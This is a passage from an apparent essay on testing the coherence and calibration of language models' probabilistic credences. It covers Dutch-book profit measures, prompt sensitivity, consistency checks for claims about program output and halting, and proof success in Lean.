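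Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The average squared errors varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models' rankings on the two measures nearly matched, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Andrews and Sarkar still warn against treating coherence as accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent but inaccurate.

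Irrelevant details in the prompt could also increase the profit tenfold. GPT-OSS-120B became more coherent when it was given counts of how often past returns fell in each range, but less coherent when it was told to start by counting them itself. If such details can change a model's credences this much, it is doubtful that the model has one settled credence to measure.

These studies are about elections, news and stocks, but the method carries over to mathematics, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that the method shares its underlying principle with logical induction. The tester has to decide which logical relationships to count. If the tester counts only those built into the questions, a model can give a theorem a credence of 0.3 without penalty, as Pettigrew's standard also allows. If the tester counted every relationship in arithmetic, the test would only measure whether the model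 knows the answers.

### Claims about code

Such questions are easy to write about programs. A tester can ask a model for its credences that a program returns 0, that it returns 1, and that it returns either 0 or 1, then check without running the program whether the first two add up to the third.

For most claims about a program's output, though, running the program takes little computation and lets us measure accuracy directly. Barkan and colleagues used this method to show that models overestimate their success on programming tasks.

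Calibration is harder to measure for credences about termination. Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.9 to each of 100 programs eventually halting, and 80 of them halt within an hour. Some of the other 20 may halt later, so the true frequency could be anywhere from 80% to 100%, and we can't tell whether 0.9 was too high or too low. Dropping the 20 unsettled programs would make the measurement worse, because only programs that halted would remain, and a model that always predicted halting would look perfect. Here, too, a consistency check can find some errors without waiting. The credence that a program halts within a thousand steps must not exceed the credence that it halts within a million, and neither may exceed the credence that it ever halts.

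A formal proof can settle some of the remaining cases without relying on the model's confidence, but models don't always find one. Dekoninck and colleagues tested models on 53 recent research results that human reviewers had chosen as reasonable to formalize. The best model, Opus 5.5, produced a proof that Lean accepted 47.2% of the time.
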